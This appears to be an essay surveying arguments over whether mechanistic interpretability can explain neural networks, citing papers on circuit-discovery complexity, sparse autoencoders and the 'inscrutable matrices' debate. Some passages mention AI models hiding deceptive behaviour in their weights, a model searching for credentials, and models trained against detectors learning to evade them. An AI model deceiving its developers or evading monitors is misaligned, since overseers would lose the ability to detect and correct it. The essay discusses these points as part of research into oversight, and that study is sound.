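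Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that understanding is closely related to compression. We understand a series of observations if we have something shorter that lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. But they add that compression isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and usually no easier to understand. How much an explanation may leave out depends on its purpose. They quote Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Somebody who wants to make a model more polite can ignore details that matter to somebody who must guarantee it will never help build a weapon. The objection about unusual cases is therefore serious for guarantees, but it doesn't make a less precise explanation false.

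### A record of disappointing methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. In their view, more than a decade of research has produced excitement but almost no lasting results. Their examples include feature visualisation, whose images are often strange and hard to match with a concept, and the BERT neurons that seemed to change meaning between collections of text.

They also discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. The maps often look convincing, but some methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so those maps can't have shown much about what the network had learned. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. They found a group of components that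 seemed responsible, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The last example is Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority after they did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott report the result correctly but leave out much of what the DeepMind team, Smith and colleagues, wrote. The team reduced its fundamental research on SAEs "for the moment" but kept them as one of its tools. It moved to other interpretability projects, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. It still considered it crucial to interpret the concepts in a model's activations.

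The linear probe also reads the model's activations. It resembles representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. So the DeepMind result is evidence for their preferred method over SAEs, but not for the claim that networks are incomprehensible. Anyone who finds a pattern for honesty and uses it to change a model has understood something about its internals, even without interpreting single neurons.

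Smith and colleagues did share one of the essay's deeper doubts. They wrote that it was unclear whether a model contains a definite set of "true concepts" for researchers to find.

The list of failures shows that researchers have repeatedly trusted their methods too soon. It is weaker evidence that large networks have no short explanation, because a bad method can fail on a network that has a good one. The list also omits lasting results, such as the account of modular addition, which later researchers corrected but did not discard. Potts adds some practical successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for analysing an image classifier to design a better one. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, helped researchers improve a rival to the transformer.

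Potts is less satisfied with the record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of circuits or activations helped. Anthropic has since used features to find a bug in a training task, a small example of the kind of success Potts was looking for.

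### Giant inscrutable matrices

Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied the best-known phrase for the pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that "we've got no idea what's actually going on" inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of modern AI. A matrix is a grid of numbers, in this case the network's weights. He argued that graphs of which words a model attends to don't help show whether the model is planning to kill people.

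That statement described what researchers knew in 2022, and it is now too strong. They can find a "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin, and they could see that Mythos Preview represented its search for credentials as risky. But none of their methods can rule out a hidden plan, so they still have no reliable answer to Yudkowsky's question. He also argued that an answer would not be enough, because discovering that a system is planning something terrible doesn't tell anyone how to build one that isn't. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds bad thoughts, they partly train it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. These are objections to relying on interpretability for safety, and they would apply even if people understood networks quite well.

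The post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* grants that a network's raw numbers are "completely unintelligible" but attributes most of the difficulty of understanding networks to what they learn about. A system that predicts human writing well has to deal with grammar, slang, chemistry and family quarrels. An equally capable system that programmers wrote in ordinary code might be just as hard to follow. The post therefore disputes the conclusion many people drew from the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", that developers should build AI out of something else.

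This is plausible for language models, but it can't be the whole explanation. A programmer can find the second-largest of ten numbers with a few lines of code, yet nobody has fully explained ARC's 432-parameter network for that task. Superposition also makes networks harder to explain. For example, some weights reflect only the need to fit many features into a small space. The network that learned modular addition is evidence that the subject does matter, because its task has a regular structure and the researchers found that structure in the weights. How hard a network is to explain seems to depend on both its subject and how it stores what it has learned.

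Yudkowsky also predicted that the contents would be "incredibly alien" even if people could see past the numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define alien concepts as those that a machine uses but that nobody could translate into terms people understand, however hard they tried. If such concepts are common and important, much of a network will stay incomprehensible. They call the opposite view the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the machine's behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. They think the field can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they present it as a conjecture and give no argument for it.

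The blogger kripken (2026) points out that networks trained on chess often compute things that players would recognise, such as the value of the pieces or whether someone can capture the queen. Human players have also learned new tactics from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. These examples are some evidence that people may be able to learn concepts that are unfamiliar today. But they are all cases in which somebody recognised or learned the concept. If a network also had concepts that nobody could learn, researchers would see only features they couldn't label, and they already see many of those.

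### Computations without a shortcut

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 5,050, at once. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to carry out all the steps. If a large network is computationally irreducible, no explanation much shorter than the computation can predict what the network will do.

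Wolfram says in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that we still lack a "scientific big picture" of what happens inside neural networks. But irreducibility doesn't rule out explaining parts of them. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he describes scientific progress as discovering more and more "pockets of computational reducibility", where shortcuts exist. Ordinary concepts work similarly. The word "rock" lets people ignore most differences between rocks.

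A useful network should contain some of these pockets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new inputs only to the extent that it has learned regularities in its training data, and a regularity allows a shorter description. A capable network is therefore unlikely to be entirely irreducible, but this argument doesn't establish how much of the computation has a shortcut. ARC's sampling test makes that question precise, and no method has yet passed it for the 432-parameter network.

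### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, it may take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved several results of this kind for multi-layer perceptrons, the simple networks that also form part of every layer of a transformer. In one of their problems, the researcher has a network M, an input x and a limit u, and has to find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that

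C(x) = M(x).

The circuit must give the same answer as the whole network when all other neurons are removed.

There are too many possible circuits to try them all. A network of 100 neurons contains about 17 trillion sets of ten, and a network of 200 contains about 1,300 times as many. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

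In general, the problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, only small circuits are sought, or an approximate answer is enough. Unless the standard assumptions of the field are wrong, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

It is harder still to find a small circuit that agrees with the network on every possible input. Researchers can check a proposed circuit on a single input by running it once, but if each input consists of 100 values that are either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that work on a researcher's examples often fail on others.

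Some questions turned out to be easy:

| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty for known inputs |
|---|---|
| Neurons that exceed a threshold on every example of a concept and on none of the other examples | Easy |
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's answer on its own | Hard |
| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the answer | Hard |
| A circuit of any size that gives the answer, with one neuron it can't do without | Easy |
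| Whether the answer survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group | Hard in general, but feasible for a small group |

Concept neurons are easy to find if a network has them, because a computer only has to run the network on each example and check each neuron. With 10,000 neurons and 2,000 photographs, it can make the 20 million comparisons in moments. This result doesn't show that such neurons exist. The definition is also strict, since a neuron is disqualified if it misses one dog or responds to one photograph without a dog, and few of the neurons in earlier studies would have met it.

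The circuit with one indispensable neuron is easy to find too. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is indispensable to the resulting circuit, which may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automatic method, developed by Conmy and colleagues, works much like this, which helps explain why it finds circuits with unnecessary parts.

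One can test a small group of neurons for redundancy by removing every combination of them. The six neurons that make Llama choose a word starting with a vowel after "an" have only 64 combinations, including the one that removes none.

These theorems are about the worst case. They imply that any fast method will fail on some networks, but those networks may be nothing like the ones that training produces. Proofs of this kind usually construct a network whose weights encode a problem already known to be hard. Many practical problems in the same class are manageable. For example, engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on large logical puzzles, even though puzzles of that size can be infeasible to solve in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues suggest adapting these programs to some of their circuit problems. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is a more recent attempt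 to find circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

Vaintrob makes a similar reply to an argument from cryptography. He accepts that somebody could in principle hide deceptive behaviour in a network's weights so well that no one could ever find it. But he argues that trained networks are a special case, because their behaviour had to be learnable in small steps. No general method can prove how every possible program will behave, yet engineers have proved important properties of large programs, including versions of the Linux operating system's core. The comparison is somewhat generous to his side, since people wrote those programs and could organise them to make the proofs easier.

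Adolfi and colleagues also allow that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give unreliable circuits. The verb-agreement circuit in Llama is a more encouraging example. Nobody has shown that its 200 neurons are the smallest possible set, but researchers can learn something from the circuit even if they aren't. A proof that a circuit is hard to find also doesn't imply that people couldn't understand it once they had it.

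### A mechanism that people designed

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue that experts already understand neural networks, because people designed the mechanism, know what each network is for, and know which mathematical function it is supposed to approximate. They add that many systems, including pendulums and databases, behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, yet nobody calls those incomprehensible. They believe that describing the networks as mysterious mainly helps companies sell AI.

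In a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, tiny differences at the start soon change the whole path. Physicists still understand it, because they know its equations and why those equations make its motion hard to predict. So failing to predict a network's every answer does not prove that nobody understands the network.

In his reply, kripken uses three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr. These are a system's goal, the method it uses to reach that goal, and, at the lowest level, the physical or mathematical machinery that carries out the method. With neural networks, people know the goal and the machinery but usually not the method. Someone playing against an unfamiliar chess program is in the same position. They know that it plays chess and runs on a laptop, but this doesn't help them beat it. It would help to know that the program looks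 only three moves ahead, because they could then prepare a threat that takes four.

Guest and colleagues ask why someone who understands one artificial neuron should not also understand thousands. One answer is that a group can do things that a single neuron can't. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the network has to output 1 only if they differ. One ReLU neuron can't do this. Two neurons can, if a later neuron adds their outputs:

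ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The same neurons would compute something else with different weights, so the design of a neuron doesn't reveal which function a trained network computes. According to kripken, large enough networks can in principle carry out any algorithm, although nobody knows how many of them training can find.

The clearest answer to Guest and colleagues comes from research on small networks. Networks trained on the same modular addition task learned at least two versions of the method, called the clock and the pizza, and researchers had to examine the weights to tell them apart. ARC designed its 432-parameter network, knows the task and has all the weights, but can't explain how the network gets most of its answers.

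Guest and colleagues accept that people don't understand the data that a network has stored in compressed form. For kripken, this concedes the main point, because there are many ways to compress data and nobody chose the one the network uses. He borrows an example from the writer Ted Chiang. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. A network that had done this would contain a method as well as data, and anyone who saw it as a database would miss the most interesting thing about it.

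The disagreement is partly about what "understand" means, and kripken doesn't think Guest and colleagues use the word wrongly. They are right that gaps in our knowledge of networks are no reason to think networks are conscious or beyond science. But someone can understand a network in their sense without knowing whether it has learned a rule or memorised examples, which is usually what people want to find out.

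### Useful results or full understanding

By late 2025, researchers who study the insides of networks disagreed about how complete an understanding to aim for. Nanda had given up on complete understanding as his team's goal and wanted to judge research by measurable tasks that stand in for a particular safety problem. His team had already explained why in its post about SAEs. To find out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, for example, researchers may not need every true feature of the model, and a decent approximation could be enough.

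Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who built the weight-sparse models, defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to looking for a bug by making a program print a few values at a time, which gives small clues that may suggest the wrong explanation. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the whole program as it runs, often shows at once that several assumptions were false. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

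He thinks researchers can measure progress even without an exact definition of full understanding. For instance, they can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. By the strictest measures he knows of, all existing methods get "a score of precisely zero". On weaker measures he sees a large advance. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, for one simple behaviour. His team's sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained those models to be readable. He suggests a readable model on the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, as the next target.

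Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, and one commenter on his post thought it probably was, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold all of it. Gao could reply that a person only needs to answer one question at a time, looking up the relevant details as needed. But the commenter argued that being certain of even one answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it. This is also difficult in practice, because some parts of a network take over when others are removed.

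Another commenter defended the ambitious goal with a warning like Yudkowsky's about detectors. If developers use a partial method to improve a model's behaviour, the model may learn to evade that method. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and it would help developers correct the cause of a problem as well as its symptoms. The first commenter also wanted such research to continue, but doubted that the name still fitted. If the research aims only for more reliable answers than today's methods give, without certainty, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach.
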